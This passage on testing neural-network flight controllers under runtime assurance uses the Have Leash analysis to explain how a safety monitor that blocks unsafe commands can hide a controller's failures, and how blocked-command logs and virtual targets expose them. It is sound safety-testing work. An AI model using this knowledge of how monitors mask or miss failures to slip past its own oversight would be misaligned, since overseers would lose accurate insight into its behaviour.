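Involving more people and harder conditions at each level is sensible, but it doesn't show that trust is calibrated, because every operator might accept a monitor while wrongly believing that it covers a certain hazard. The numbers on the two scales are not equivalent either, so operators could still overtrust a system at level 7 on both. A stricter version could require operators at each trust level to predict the system's behaviour in new situations and set a maximum prediction error.

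A hazard analysis can specify what those predictions should cover. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A safety filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area, and a safety pilot on board could take over.

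In this method, analysts examine how each command could be dangerous, for example by coming too late, lasting too long or not coming at all. The resulting requirements include telling the pilot when the filter has failed and automatically handing over control. The pilot must also know that the filter does not enforce softer limits, such as staying out of the leader's jet wash. According to the analysis, designers should set acceptable rates of misses and false alarms.

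These requirements cover what pilots receive from the system but not what they believe. A tester could turn them into a calibration test by asking pilots which situations the filter will handle, then staging those situations in a simulator. If pilots expect the filter to steer them out of jet wash, the briefing has failed even if it stated the limit correctly.

Guidance does not ensure consistent testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI.

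### When a safe test hides the controller's mistakes

Livermore and Leonard describe runtime assurance as a "sandbox" in which unverified software can run while a runtime monitor enforces flight-safety limits. This lets flight testers push the software harder to find out where it fails. But if the monitor corrects every dangerous command, the aircraft's path will show few of the software's failures.

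Suppose controller A gives an unsafe command in 1 flight in 100, controller B does so in 20 flights in 100, and the monitor stops 98% of unsafe commands. The chance of completing 100 flights without a violation is 98% with A and 67% with B. A tester who starts out thinking A and B equally likely, and then sees 100 flights without a violation, should still think there is about a 41% chance that the controller is B. With a log of blocked commands, the tester could distinguish the controllers much more easily, because on average they would find blocked commands in about one flight with A and about 20 with B.

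Operators who see 100 smooth flights may credit the controller, even if the monitor blocked some of its commands during those flights. To help operators judge the controller fairly, testers need to show them a log of the blocked commands. Researchers could test the effect of the log by showing it to half of the operators and asking all of them how well the controller would perform without the monitor.

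The Have Leash plan would record the inputs and outputs of both the neural network and the filter, and whether the filter was active. It treats lost data as a hazard because testers would have to repeat the flight. In some flights, a scripted controller would replace the neural network so testers can create known dangers and see whether the filter responds correctly.

A blocked command does not prove that an accident would have followed. The filter may have acted too early, or the controller might have corrected itself a moment later. Testers can restart a simulation from the recorded state and let the controller continue without the filter to see whether an accident follows, though the result is only as reliable as the simulation. As with the humanoid robot's filter, testers should group altered commands into episodes rather than count each one as a separate intervention.

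A safety pilot who takes over early can also hide the monitor's failures, because the monitor never reaches the point where it should have acted and testers cannot tell whether it would have worked. Have Leash adds a further layer, an envelope protection monitor that returns control to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits on quantities such as speed or angle of attack. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues ask how much margin the filter needs to avoid triggering this layer too often and ending the tests. An earlier flight test, Have Raider, left collision avoidance to the safety pilot and only recorded when the automatic system would have acted, so it could not show whether the system's manoeuvre would have worked.

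Testers can also let the controller make its mistake where nothing is at risk. Livermore and Leonard describe flying a real aircraft towards one that exists only in a computer, while the onboard software treats both as real. For spacecraft, the readiness-level paper suggests keeping two craft 50 kilometres apart while their software believes they are one kilometre apart. Testers could then switch off the collision monitor and watch the controller fail, or leave the monitor on and see whether it prevents the simulated collision. Operators who watched both tests could judge the controller and the monitor separately, based on what each did.
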